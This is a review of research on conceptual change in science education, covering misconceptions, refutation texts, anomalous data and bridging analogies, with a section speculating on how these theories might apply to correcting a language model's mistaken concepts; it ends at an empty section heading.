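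Strike and Posner accepted part of this criticism. In the early 1990s they revised the theory to include learners' goals and motivation, and to allow for less explicit learning. *Misconceptions Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow*, a review essay on biology teaching, describes a later "warming trend", in which researchers study how motivation, learning strategies and beliefs about knowledge affect conceptual change. *Beyond Evidence-Based Belief Formation* argues more broadly that ideas about how people ought to reason have led research on cognitive change in an unproductive direction.

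diSessa reports that Posner and colleagues maintained their theory was about knowledge and did not describe what happens in a student's mind or tell teachers how to teach. This is a possible defence of the theory, but it means the theory only accounts for when a change of mind would be reasonable and doesn't predict when students will change their minds. Many science educators organised their lessons around its four conditions anyway.

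### Chi's three kinds of change

The psychologist Michelene Chi argues that the right way to correct a mistake depends on what kind of mistake it is. The simplest kind in her *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008) is a single false belief. For example, a student may think that sound travels faster through air than through steel. The student has the right property, speed, and has only ranked the two materials wrongly, so a sentence that contradicts the belief may well correct it. In one study, 12 eighth-grade students held 31 stable false beliefs about blood circulation, such as the belief that the heart supplies blood with oxygen. They revised 71% of these beliefs when the text they read directly refuted them. Some beliefs also changed when the text only stated the correct fact.

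A mental model is an organised set of beliefs that someone uses to explain and predict. A young child may think the earth is a flat disc, for example, and will then say that people could fall off the edge. Correcting one belief at a time can transform such a model if the corrections include the beliefs that matter most to it. In one study, 12 of 20 children had acquired a spherical model of the earth by fifth grade. In another, eight students thought that blood travels in a single loop through the heart and body. Five of them corrected their model after reading a text and explaining it to themselves.

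These groups are small. A more informative result is that, across several studies, the 22 students who held the single-loop model each had between 5 and 35 correct beliefs about the circulation. A student can evidently hold many correct beliefs and still fit them into a false model.

The hardest change is to move a concept to a different category. People often treat heat as a kind of substance, and say that coldness flows out of ice into the water around it. What they are describing is fast molecules colliding with slower ones and speeding them up, while losing speed themselves. No hot or cold substance moves between the ice and the water. Contradicting the belief doesn't help much, because a student who hears that ice contains no cold substance may wonder what other substance it contains. Chi's later chapter, *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It* (2013),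 explains that such beliefs give heat a kind of property it can't have, whereas an ordinary false belief gives the wrong value for a property that the thing can have.

Chi considers heat transfer an emergent process, in which a pattern results from many independent interactions that nobody directs. Migrating geese, for example, form a V because each bird looks for the position where flying is easiest, whereas aeroplanes may fly in the same shape only because a lead pilot has told the others where to go. To understand heat, students have to realise that they have put it in the wrong category, and they must already know the right one to move it there. Most have never learned about emergent processes, so Chi recommends teaching that category first.

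In the main illustration of a failed correction, Law and Ogborn (1988) asked students to program a computer with their own ideas about motion. One student expected the program to give gravity as the cause of an apple's fall. When it didn't, she rewrote the rule twice and patched several others. She was willing to change her mind, but every version kept the assumption that any motion needs something to supply a force.

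One student's program can't establish that category mistakes resist piecemeal correction in general. In 2008 Chi knew of no research that had confronted students with the category mistake itself, though Amin and colleagues report that some later lessons based on the theory had some success. The theory also risks circularity, because Chi defines robust misconceptions as those that result from a wrong category. It therefore needs another way to identify categories, and Chi's test is whether a description makes sense, even if it is false. "The glass is green" makes sense even if the glass is colourless, but "the baseball game is green" makes no sense, so glasses and games belong to different categories.

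### Coherent theories or knowledge in pieces

Researchers disagree about whether a student who misunderstands force has a single wrong concept of it. Some think that children's ideas form a fairly coherent theory, so that changing one part affects the rest. Others think that what looks like a theory is a loose collection of ideas, and that different situations bring out different ones.

*Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) describes how concepts change along with the theories that contain them. A child at first thinks that being small and helpless is what makes something a baby, and later sees these traits as consequences of how animals reproduce. Learners may also create a new category, such as "celestial body", that changes how they think of the earth. In the most radical cases, the beliefs of one theory can't be expressed in the concepts of the other. Carey and the psychologists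 Carol Smith and Marianne Wiser have argued that children begin with one concept where physicists have two, weight and density. A child with only the one concept could not state that a log is heavier than a nail but less dense.

Stella Vosniadou argues that children hold a "framework theory", a set of assumptions they are mostly unaware of, such as that unsupported things fall and that space has an up and a down. A child who uses these assumptions to make sense of being told that the earth is round may conclude that it is flat and round like a pancake, with people living on top. Vosniadou accepts that children's theories are less systematic and abstract than scientists' theories.

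The evidence on force comes from a 2002 study by Ioannides and Vosniadou, as described in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force* (diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly, 2004). Ioannides and Vosniadou showed simple drawings to 105 Greek pupils, from kindergarten to ninth grade, and asked 27 questions about whether there was a force on an object. Almost 90% of the pupils consistently used one of seven meanings of "force". Some thought force was something that big or heavy objects have inside them, while others thought objects acquired it when they moved and lost it when they stopped.

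Andrea diSessa's opposing view, called knowledge in pieces, is that people's intuitive physics consists largely of hundreds or thousands of small explanatory ideas, such as "more effort begets more result". These ideas seem so obvious that nobody asks for a reason. About half a dozen of them produce the two-force explanation of the thrown ball when triggered together. In this view, learning physics means learning when each idea applies, and teachers can build on the ideas students already have. For example, the "force" that students see in the rising ball is roughly what physicists call momentum.

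To test the coherent view, diSessa and colleagues put a similar set of questions to 30 pupils, from preschool to high school. Only five pupils' answers fully matched any of the seven meanings, and all five matched the vaguest, "gravity and other". Even when they left out the preschoolers and allowed errors on 20% of the question sets, only 10 of the remaining 21 pupils matched a meaning.

Some new questions used physically equivalent situations that look different. One ball moved in a circle on a string, and another inside a circular tube. Twelve of the 18 pupils whose answers the researchers analysed said that the forces differed. In another test, two blocks leaned against each other, and 13 of 19 pupils described the forces differently depending on which block was leaning on which. None of the seven meanings predicts these changes.

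Each side answers the other's evidence. Ioannides and Vosniadou say that a pupil who uses one meaning of force for resting objects and another for moving ones is still coherent, because the pupil keeps the two kinds of case apart. They also argue that if ideas begin as fragments, the youngest children should be the least consistent, yet 13 of their 15 kindergartners fitted one of the meanings. diSessa and colleagues reply that their theory predicts growing consistency only as students approach real competence in physics, which none of these pupils had. They also object that Ioannides and Vosniadou never clearly define coherence.

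Supporters of coherence can attribute inconsistent answers to half-learned lessons. That explanation doesn't fit the second study well, because none of its high school pupils had taken a physics class and none of the younger ones remembered being taught about force. But some of the inconsistency was probably noise, because four of the 21 older pupils gave different answers when they heard an identical question twice.

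More studies haven't settled the matter. In *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, Clark (2014) reports that consistency has varied substantially across an international series of studies, though not between two Turkish cities. *Misconceptions Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow* concludes that both views are useful, citing a chemistry study in which small intuitive ideas best explained some of the students' mistakes and broader frameworks explained others. According to Amin and colleagues, most researchers now agree that a person's understanding is a system of many elements whose behaviour varies somewhat with context. This view is closer to diSessa's position than the field's view was in the 1980s, but it leaves open how much of the system changes when a learner corrects one part.

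### Predictions for a trained model

None of these theories was about language models, so the predictions that follow are inferences from them.

Posner's plausibility condition is the easiest to apply to AI models. If it holds for them, the same amount of fine-tuning should implant a claim more deeply when the claim fits what the model has already learned than when it conflicts with it. The model might repeat both claims equally often, but it should reason from the plausible one more readily and defend it better when challenged.

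Nobody has shown that a model feels dissatisfaction, and training doesn't require it. The weights change whether or not the model registers a conflict, and scoring one token at a time doesn't directly penalise a model for giving two answers that contradict each other. A model may also write that it now sees its mistake when its weights haven't changed. Much of what researchers have learned about students' motivation may have no counterpart in a model.

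Chi's theory implies that correcting single beliefs will not repair a category mistake. Suppose a model has learned that whales are fish. Researchers could train one copy on separate corrections, such as that whales breathe through a blowhole, not gills, and another on an explanation that whales are mammals. They could then ask both copies questions that appeared in neither training set, such as why a shark suffocates out of water and a whale doesn't. The first copy should do worse. If enough separate corrections improved the answers to these questions as much as the explanation did, Chi's account would not hold for models.

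This prediction rests on two assumptions about students that may not hold for a model. Chi thinks students must become aware of their category mistake, but fine-tuning can change a model's weights without that awareness. Students also struggle with heat because they lack the category of emergent processes, which a language model's training text probably covers. Reclassifying heat may therefore be more like reclassifying whales for a model, which most children eventually do without much trouble.

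The coherent-theory and knowledge-in-pieces views differ on how far a correction should spread. If a model's concept works like a theory, changing a central assumption should also change the answers that depend on it, even on questions that look nothing like the training examples. If the concept is in pieces, the correction should work in situations that resemble those examples, and the old answer should return in others. Researchers could test this by correcting a model's mistakes about balls on strings and then asking it about balls in tubes.

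The result may depend on the model, since Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models had more consistent beliefs. However, they did not try to correct any of those beliefs.

The pieces may also differ between people and models. According to diSessa, people form them through everyday experience of the physical world, but a model trained on text may have habits tied to particular words, such as refusing requests that contain the verb "kill". In Carey's most radical cases, the learner has only the old concepts and so can't yet express the new theory. A language model may have been trained on the writings of both the chemists who thought burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston and those who replaced phlogiston with oxygen. It could then state the new theory correctly while still relying on the old one elsewhere, so a correct statement is weaker evidence of conceptual change in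 a model than in a child.

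## Experiments with anomalies and refutation texts

*The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) describes a class in which a teacher dropped two blocks of different weights to show that heavy things don't fall faster than light ones. The blocks landed together, but many of the students who had expected the heavier one to land first refused to accept the result. Two of them reasoned that the blocks had fallen at different speeds, but that a drop of about a metre was too short to show it. Others decided that the blocks must weigh the same.

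An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what a learner's present concept predicts. Teachers use anomalies to produce the dissatisfaction that Posner and colleagues thought must come before conceptual change. Chinn and Brewer collected cases from classrooms, laboratories and the history of science to find out how people respond to anomalies.

### Seven responses to an anomaly

Their list has seven responses, and the person gives up the old theory in only one of them. The simplest response is to ignore the data. In one study, a ninth-grade girl believed that eating mustard causes colds and that the type of candy bar makes no difference. The researcher showed her records in which neither food was related to who caught a cold. She read the candy-bar records correctly, but in the mustard records she pointed to the cases that fit her theory and ignored the two that didn't.

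Someone who rejects data, by contrast, gives a reason. Some students who thought that a light bulb uses up electric current said the apparatus was "bust" when two meters showed the same current on both sides of the bulb. In a chemistry laboratory, 45% of the undergraduates whose results contradicted their expectations wrongly said the results were in error.

People can also exclude the data, which means treating them as something the theory doesn't have to explain. Children of six or seven who believed that every block balances at its middle tried to balance blocks on a rail. When the ones with lead hidden in one end kept falling off, the children declared them impossible to balance and stopped worrying about them. People can also hold the data in abeyance, which means leaving them to be explained later. An undergraduate who had taken five physics courses read about experiments in quantum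 mechanics that contradicted his picture of the world. He wrote, "I'll tell you in 20 years," and kept his picture.

A person who reinterprets data accepts them but explains them with the old theory. One participant guessed that a city child had drawn a picture because it showed a television character, and the participant assumed that city children watch more television. On learning that a farm child had drawn it, the participant decided that the character came from the child's imagination. Other people make a peripheral change, altering a minor part of the theory to protect the main part. One of Galileo's opponents admitted that he could see mountains on the moon through the telescope, but proposed that they lay inside a transparent crystal sphere, so that the moon was still perfectly round.

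The seventh response is to change the theory's central beliefs. The leading defenders of phlogiston eventually did this, adopting the oxygen theory one by one after more than a decade of experiments.

Chinn and Brewer derive the list from three decisions a person makes: whether to believe the data, whether the data can be explained, and whether the theory has to change. They argue that the seven responses cover every psychologically plausible combination. They chose their examples to illustrate the categories, so the list doesn't show how common each response is. Some cases could also fit more than one category. For example, a student who insists that the two falling blocks weigh the same might be rejecting the demonstration or reinterpreting it.

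A model in training can't attribute an anomaly to faulty apparatus, but it can make something like a peripheral change. In the earlier example of the stamped files, an assistant that learns to protect files that are "stamped, or look like a medical record" has accommodated the counterexample but kept most of its mistaken concept.

### When a contradiction changes a concept

Two studies of the same misconception had very different results. Many young people think that the weight of a sunken object determines how much water it displaces, when its volume does. Rowell and Dawson (1983) let 12 people who believed the weight theory observe results that contradicted it, and three changed to the volume theory. Burbules and Linn (1988) designed a lesson that also used contradictory results, and more than 70% of the adolescents who took it changed theory in one session. Twelve people are too few for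 a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that the learners and the rest of the lesson matter a lot.

One factor is how entrenched the old belief is. A belief is entrenched if it has a lot of evidence behind it, helps to explain many other things, or serves a personal or social goal. In one experiment, Chinn and Brewer varied entrenchment themselves, since it would be circular to call a belief entrenched merely because people don't give it up. Undergraduates read about the theory that a meteor impact killed the dinosaurs. One group read many pieces of evidence for it, including the discovery of the crater, while the other read only one. Both groups then saw data that contradicted the theory, and the students who had read more evidence for it were less likely to abandon it.

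The same researchers gave undergraduates texts on relativity and quantum mechanics, which contradict some deeply held beliefs. Many of the students understood the new theories well enough to answer questions about situations the texts hadn't covered, but didn't believe the theories. None showed signs of abandoning their old beliefs when they read about experiments that contradicted them. So a learner who applies a concept correctly to new cases may understand it without having adopted it.

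Personal goals can have a similar effect. In a study by Sherman and Kunda, heavy caffeine consumers were less persuaded than others by a report linking caffeine to a serious disease, and they rated the research methods as less sound.

People also hold on to a theory when they have nothing to put in its place. Alfred Wegener had good evidence that the continents had moved, including matching coastlines and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. But the forces he proposed were much too weak to move a continent, and his idea became respectable only when plate tectonics provided a mechanism. Similarly, in experiments by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, children who saw records linking one kind of cola to colds did not acknowledge the link until they had thought of an explanation for it.

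Background knowledge can help or hinder a change of mind. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave students with settled views on whether capital punishment deters crime a study that contradicted those views, and the students became less sure. After reading a critique of the study's methods, they became more convinced of their original position than they were at the start. Chinn and Brewer conclude that knowing less can make it easier to change one's mind, because the learner has fewer reasons to dismiss the evidence. But a learner who knows too little won't see the conflict. In a study of electrical circuits, people with better-developed ideas of how circuits work were more likely to revise their beliefs when they saw anomalous results, apparently because the others lacked the distinctions needed to interpret them.

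Doubts about the quality of the data can also lead people to reject anomalies. Michael Gorman asked people to discover a rule by testing examples, and warned some of them that any result contradicting their hypothesis had a 20% chance of being wrong. Those he warned often rejected the contradictory results, as if all of them belonged to the faulty 20%.

These experiments suggest that a contradiction works better when the learner has little reason to dismiss the evidence and also receives a believable explanation, which a text can supply.

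### How a refutation text works

A refutation text states a common misconception, says that it is wrong, and explains the correct account. Here is a short example:

> Many people think that summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun. This is wrong. The earth is closest to the sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. We have seasons because the earth's axis is tilted. In June the northern half tilts towards the sun, so sunlight strikes it more directly and the days are longer. In December the southern half tilts towards the sun, which is why Australia has its summer then.

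The first sentence states the misconception and the second rejects it. The third is an anomaly for anyone who believes distance causes the seasons, and the rest gives the correct explanation. A conventional textbook would give the explanation without mentioning the mistake. Researchers call that an expository text, and experiments usually compare refutation texts with it.

The best-known explanation of why refutation might help is the Knowledge Revision Components framework (KReC), which Kendeou and O'Brien set out in 2014. Its first assumption is that nothing erases an idea from long-term memory, so a reader who thinks that distance from the sun causes the seasons will still have that idea in memory after reading a text that refutes it. The second is that reading about something automatically brings related memories to mind, so stating the misconception makes the reader think of it.

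Because the correction follows immediately, the reader has both ideas in working memory, which holds the few things a person can think about at one time, and can more easily notice that they conflict. The reader can also connect the new idea to the old one, so that both become part of what the reader knows about seasons. The two ideas then compete. The explanation strengthens the new idea by linking the tilted axis to other facts, such as long summer days and the Australian summer. If the new idea becomes strong enough, it comes to mind instead of the old one when someone later asks about the seasons.

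On this account, an expository text often fails because readers fit the new information into their old idea without noticing the conflict. *Refutation texts and argumentation for conceptual change* (Asterhan and Resnick, 2019) reviews evidence that it helps to say outright that the misconception is wrong. Learners who had to compare a correct and an incorrect account without being told which was wrong did less well, especially if they held the misconception.

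The framework's first assumption is about human memory and may not apply to a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the old idea, so experiments on models are needed to find out whether that idea survives.

### How much refutation texts help

Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, pooled 44 comparisons in which one group read a refutation text and another group studied the same material in some other form, usually an expository text. The comparisons involved 3,869 people. To combine different tests, they converted each result to a measure called Hedges' g:

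$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2) - 9}\right)\frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the refutation group and the comparison group, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of those groups, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within the groups. The bracket corrects for small samples slightly exaggerating the effect. A g of 0 means the text made no difference on average.

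The pooled result was g = 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.51. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a difference of about six points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text does better than about 66% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the text had no effect. This is a useful gain for a change that takes so little effort, but the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal.

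The estimate of g = 0.41 is probably optimistic, because researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments. A standard adjustment for missing studies reduced g to 0.28. The 36 comparisons from journal articles averaged 0.45, while the six from dissertations and theses averaged 0.11, which was not distinguishable from zero. However, another of Schroeder and Kucera's tests found no sign of publication bias, and they judged that such bias did not change their main conclusion.

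The benefit did not appear to depend on when people took the test. It averaged 0.39 on the same day and 0.43 eight days to a month later. However, these averages come from different studies, so they don't show how long the effect lasted in any one group of readers. Only two comparisons tested people after more than a month.

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) is a larger, preregistered meta-analysis of 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished, with 294 effect sizes and 10,265 participants. Refutation texts increased accurate beliefs, with an overall effect of g = 0.37 on tests taken after reading and 0.36 for the change from before reading to after. They reduced inaccurate beliefs by a similar amount. The average effect was 0.39 in published studies and 0.31 in unpublished ones. This difference was not significant,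 so the low figure for theses in the earlier analysis may have been partly due to chance. The two analyses draw on much of the same research, so they don't confirm each other independently.

Danielson and colleagues tested 26 possible moderators, such as the topic, the age of the readers and the type of question, but none explained why some studies found larger effects than others. The researchers take this as a sign that refutation texts work consistently, and as support for KReC, because a basic process in working memory should operate for any reader and any subject.

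The 95% prediction interval for the effect of refutation texts on accurate beliefs, measured on tests after reading, runs from -0.53 to 1.26. This interval estimates where the true effect would lie in a new study. The effect evidently varies a lot, and nobody yet knows what it depends on. The analysis had little chance of detecting the influence of some moderators. For example, only five studies took place outside North America and Europe. A teacher can expect refutation to help on average, but can't tell from these results whether a particular text will.

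The analysis found no evidence of a widespread increase in belief when a text repeats a misconception in order to refute it, which is a common worry. Refutation texts had no detectable effect on people's attitudes or emotions, though only seven studies measured each.

In a later experiment, Mason and Geller (*Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, 2025) followed 95 undergraduates for two weeks. They first asked the students whether each of six common misconceptions about science was true. Every student then read refutation texts about three of them and expository texts about the other three. The two versions were almost identical, except that the expository version left out the misconception and its refutation. The percentages below show how often students said a misconception was true.

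| Text | Before reading | Right after reading | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Expository | 66% | 40% | 45% |

The refutation texts did better at both later tests, although some of the benefit had faded after two weeks. Right after reading, the expository texts produced a drop of 26 percentage points, compared with 40 for the refutation texts, so the correct explanation alone seems to account for much of the improvement.

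After each text, the students rated from 1 to 5 how surprising and how confusing they had found it. Among students who had held a misconception, each extra point of surprise was associated with nearly triple the odds of rejecting the misconception immediately afterwards, and nearly double the odds two weeks later. Confusion did not predict rejection at either time. Refutation texts surprised readers more, and this statistically accounted for part of their advantage. But Mason and Geller measured surprise and did not manipulate it, and readers who have just changed their minds may well report more surprise as a result. The finding doesn't show that surprise causes revision, but it is a reason to test whether it does.

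### Single beliefs and whole concepts

Many of the misconceptions in this research are isolated claims, such as that ostriches bury their heads in the sand or that people use only 10% of their brains. A reader can drop either claim without reorganising the rest of what they know. Critics therefore say that refutation corrects single propositions more readily than it changes concepts. Danielson and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They point out that someone who learns that COVID-19 vaccines don't cause infertility may understand no more about viruses or fertility than before. Learning how the greenhouse effect works, however, may change a person's whole idea of global warming. They argue that correcting a misconception counts as conceptual change only if researchers can show that the reader has restructured what they know.

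Tests often can't show whether students changed their concepts. *Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology* (Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik, 2023) reviewed experiments with many kinds of biology lesson and found large benefits over traditional teaching. Refutation texts were the most effective single method. But publication bias and the number of participants strongly influenced the effect sizes, and many studies measured only superficial outcomes, such as whether students had learned additional facts. The most successful lessons also tended to cover simpler subjects, such as the human cardiovascular system. The review is therefore better evidence that students learned some biology than that they changed their concepts.

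A superficial test may also miss real learning. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, readers of refutation texts did no better than other readers on true-or-false questions, but gave significantly better explanations in their own words. This isn't a general rule, since Danielson and colleagues found average effects of 0.45 for closed questions and 0.39 for open ones, a difference that was not significant.

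Asterhan and Resnick's experiment on evolution is the most direct reply to the criticism, because evolution is clearly a whole concept. Understanding it means combining several ideas, including that members of a species differ from one another and that nature doesn't aim at a goal. They recruited 100 undergraduates with no university background in the natural sciences and gave them either an expository text or a refutation text, which was the same text with short additions that identified common misconceptions as wrong. The students then judged statements about how traits had evolved in animals that weren't in the text, justified each judgement, and wrote a full explanation of their own.

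Asterhan and Resnick scored each student by the share of the possible improvement they achieved, so a rise from 40 to 70 out of 100 would count as half. Right after reading, the refutation group had gained 43% on average, and the expository group had made no progress. A week later the figures were 46% and 9%. The groups differed by more than 0.9 standard deviations both times, over twice the average effect in the meta-analyses. On the written explanation, three quarters of the refutation group improved substantially, compared with just over half of the expository group. Some students also discussed typical mistakes with a partner after reading, but this had no measurable additional effect.

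This result fits poorly with a strict reading of Chi's theory, which predicts that refuting mistakes one at a time should do little to help people understand an emergent process such as evolution. But the refutation text also explained the whole theory of evolution. The expository text did too and was much less effective, so the refutations may have helped readers see that the explanation conflicted with their own ideas. The study used only one refutation text on one subject, and its tests covered the same mistakes that the text had named. Asterhan and Resnick note that positive results are less common for complex concepts than for isolated beliefs.

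People may also change what they say without changing how they reason. Lithander, Geraci and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students’ and Teachers’ Later Reasoning*, studied false beliefs about learning, such as the idea that people learn better when teaching matches their "learning style". Participants judged true and false statements, and some then received corrections. Later they judged the statements again and rated the reasoning of people in short stories. In one story, Juan decides that he is a "kinesthetic learner", so he moves around and chews gum while reading his textbook. A participant who had really given up the myth should find Juan's reasoning poor.

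The researchers expected corrections to change stated beliefs but not reasoning. In the first experiment, with 110 students tested a week later, corrections improved both. Students who read the statements again without corrections became less accurate, perhaps because the myths seemed more familiar. In a separate experiment, teachers also updated their stated beliefs, but their judgements of the stories did not improve. The researchers had suspected that years of training and practice would make these ideas harder to change in teachers, which fits the findings on entrenchment. But other differences between the two experiments could explain why the teachers' results differed from the students'.

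The first experiment also raises a problem for KReC. Being told "this statement is false" helped students as much as reading the same verdict with an explanation, although according to KReC the new idea wins because of the explanation. One possible reason is that a bare verdict is enough for a single statement, and explanation matters more when a learner has to rebuild a concept. The experiment used only single statements, so it can't test this possibility.

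Refutation may change what people do if it comes with other help. In *Optimizing self-organized study orders*, students learned to recognise painters' styles and chose the order in which they studied the paintings. The intervention refuted mistaken beliefs about study methods and prompted students to think about their own learning. It led them to interleave more, that is, to mix the painters together instead of studying them one at a time. The comparison group received neither part, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change was due to the refutation.

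## Tutoring studies of bridging analogies

A lesson can start from something the learner already gets right, instead of from a mistake as a refutation text does. The best-studied example concerns a book lying on a table. Gravity pulls the book down, and since the book stays put, physicists conclude that the table pushes it up equally hard. Clement (1987), in *Overcoming Students' Misconceptions in Physics*, reports that 76% of 112 high school students who had not yet taken physics denied this. Many students think of a table as a rigid barrier that merely blocks the book. But 96% of the same students agreed that a spring pushes up on a hand that presses it down. To a physicist the two cases are alike, because a table behaves like a very stiff spring. The book compresses it imperceptibly, and the table pushes back.

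### Anchor, target and bridge

The book on the table is the target, the case the learner gets wrong. The hand on the spring is the anchor. Stephens and Clement (2008), in *Anchoring Student Reasoning in Prior Knowledge*, define an anchor as a belief that seems self-evident to many students and roughly agrees with accepted physics. They also use the word for the case that brings out the belief. A bridging analogy, or bridge, is an intermediate case that shares some features with both the anchor and the target. In this lesson the bridge is a book resting on a thin, flexible board. The board visibly bends under the book, as the spring does under the hand, and it is a flat surface like the table.

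Simply telling students that the table is like the spring seldom worked in pilot interviews. They typically answered that a spring can push because it is flexible, but a rigid table can't. The flexible board divides this comparison into two easier ones. In Clement's lesson, the teacher asks about the table first, then the spring, then a book on foam and a book on the board, and keeps asking the class whether each case is really like the others. Several students change their minds at the board, about 35 minutes into the lesson. The teacher then describes solid objects as atoms joined by springy bonds. Finally, the class watches a beam of light reflect off a desk onto the wall. When the teacher stands on the desk, it bends, which moves the spot of light down.

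The method relies on students holding inconsistent beliefs. Clement, who draws on diSessa's idea of knowledge in pieces, thinks the same student can believe that springs push and that tables don't. Because the contradiction is between the student's own beliefs, the student can't blame it on faulty apparatus, as some did with the light bulb. The student can still deny that the two cases are alike, so tutors spend most of their effort on the comparison.

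### Anchors that failed

An example that seems obvious to a physicist may not work as an anchor for students. Clement's group expected students to agree that a brick wall pushes back on a fist that hits it, but Stephens and Clement report that only 40% did, and only 22% were confident about it. The group wanted anchors that about 70% of students would answer both correctly and confidently.

Even when most students answer an anchor question correctly, their intuition may not carry over to a similar case. When the researchers asked about two identical carts with a compressed spring between them, 96% of students correctly said that the forces on the carts are equal. When the spring was attached to one of the carts, only 32% did. The first setup is symmetric, so students could answer correctly just because nothing distinguished one cart from the other. Stephens and Clement call such an anchor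 "brittle" because a small change in the case changes the student's intuition.

For their lessons on collisions, the designers used a different case, in which two hands press on two springs with a board between them. One hand moves and the other stays still, but both springs visibly shorten by the same amount. This gave students a reason for the forces to be equal that didn't depend on the two sides doing the same thing.

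### What happened in the tutoring interviews

Brown and Clement (1989), in *Overcoming misconceptions via analogical reasoning*, analysed four interviews in which a tutor used analogies to correct a student's misconception. Two students changed their ideas noticeably and two did not. From these cases, Brown and Clement drew up a preliminary list of four conditions for success.

The student must have a usable anchor. The tutor may have to work explicitly on the connection between the anchor and the target, for instance by using bridges. The student may need to reason through the analogy with someone, rather than only hear it in a lecture or read it in a text. Finally, the student may need to form a new explanatory model of the target, here a picture of the table as slightly springy, because carrying over the abstract rule "it pushes back" may not be enough.

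Four interviews can suggest these conditions but can't show that any is necessary. In *Reasoning Through Instructional Analogies*, Kapon and diSessa (2012) tested how the conditions work in more detail. They took high school students through a longer version of the same sequence, using real books, springs and boards, and closely analysed three of the interviews. None of the three students had taken physics at school. The interviewer asked them to change their opinions only if they were truly convinced.

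Jacob first thought that the table merely blocked the book. Then the interviewer piled several books on his hand, and he decided that his hand was pushing up to balance gravity. He soon concluded that the table must be doing the same, and explained that he had overlooked this because "the table doesn't have muscles." He had no idea how a table could push, but he assumed there was an explanation and said that the floor would push on a book too. Later, after comparing a soft spring with a stiff one that barely seemed to stretch, he suggested that the atoms in the table might be compressing. The interviewer had not yet told him about springy bonds.

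Sara knew at once that her hand pushed on the book, but she wouldn't say the same of a table, which is inanimate. Bridges alone might not have helped her, because she objected to inanimate objects exerting any force at all. She was sure that the spring pushed back, and this overcame her objection. When the interviewer asked what had changed her mind about the table, she pointed out that the spring was inanimate too.

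The third student, Adam, agreed that the spring pushed, because he could feel it against his hand. But unlike Jacob and Sara, he did not find it obvious that a compressed spring tends to return to its natural length. He doubted that a spring "really knows what its natural length is", and late in the interview he still couldn't see why it would go back. When the interviewer introduced the springy bonds, Adam asked whether they were still talking about a solid. He ended by saying that he "can't fully explain why a book doesn't just fall through the desk".

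All three students gave the right answer about the spring, so a quiz would have scored them alike. But Adam lacked the idea that connects the spring to the table, which is that things that give way push back to recover their shape. Kapon and diSessa argue that people accept an analogy when it rests on ideas they already find too obvious to need explaining, and that these ideas differ between students. Jacob's case also complicates Brown and Clement's fourth condition, because he accepted the table's push and applied it to the floor before he had any model of how it worked. The model later made him more confident. With only three students, though, these findings depend heavily on how the researchers interpreted a few remarks and gestures.

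### Comparisons with other lessons

Brown and Clement (1987) tested whether bridging analogies work better than ordinary examples. They interviewed 21 high school students with no physics training, 14 of whom said that the table does not push up. They divided those 14 into two matched groups and had them think aloud while working through a written explanation. One group's explanation used a chain of bridging analogies, and the other's taught by example in a more standard way. The bridging group did significantly better on the original problem and on new ones, and rated their explanation as more understandable and believable.

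This is the cleanest evidence that the bridges themselves helped, because the two groups had the same task and differed in the text they read. It also casts doubt on the condition that students must reason interactively with a tutor, since a written text was enough for at least some of them. However, a comparison of 14 people gives only a rough estimate of the benefit, and one or two unusual students could have changed the result considerably. Thinking aloud may also have made the students reason harder than they would when reading alone.

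Brown (1994), in *Facilitating conceptual change using analogies and explanatory models*, gave a written bridging explanation, with questions throughout, to 40 high school students who had denied the upward force. Their written answers supported what the interviews had suggested, that students may reject an analogy that seems apt to a scientist and may then need bridges to accept it. Picturing the table as springy on a microscopic scale may also help them. All 40 students read a bridging explanation, so the study shows how they reasoned but not how much more they gained than they would have from another text.

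Clement's classroom experiment was larger. Two teachers in one high school gave five bridging lessons to 82 students over several months, while 50 students in two other schools followed their normal physics course. Everyone took the same multiple-choice test before the first bridging lesson and again two months after the last. The table gives the average share of available points earned.

| Topic | Bridging lessons, before | Bridging lessons, after | Normal course, before | Normal course, after |
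|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces from static objects | 19% | 81% | 19% | 43% |
| Friction | 28% | 68% | 27% | 40% |
| Colliding objects | 19% | 75% | 21% | 24% |

Over the whole test, the bridging group rose from 30% to 77% and the other group from 30% to 42%. The difference between their gains was more than two standard deviations, several times the average effect of a refutation text. The comparison with refutation texts favors the bridging lessons, because they took far more teaching time than reading a page. The gap between the groups was also smaller in Clement's later results, published in *Using Bridging Analogies and Anchoring Intuitions to Deal with Students Preconceptions* (1993). Stephens and Clement report that the bridging students in those results gained 54.6 percentage points on the forces that surfaces exert, compared with 28.2 for the other students, and 44.2 points on collisions,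 compared with 14.5.

The groups had different teachers, went to different schools and were not all at the same level, any of which could have affected the scores. To check this, Clement compared the lower-level bridging classes, whose teacher was fairly new to physics, with classes taught by a reputed master physics teacher. The bridging classes still gained 46 points, compared with 16 for the master teacher's classes. Better teachers or stronger students are therefore unlikely to account for the whole difference, although the master teacher's group had only 23 students. It is harder to tell which part of the lessons worked, because they combined anchors and bridges with long discussions, demonstrations and the microscopic model, and the control classes may have spent much less time on these problems.

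### What an overseer would need to copy the method

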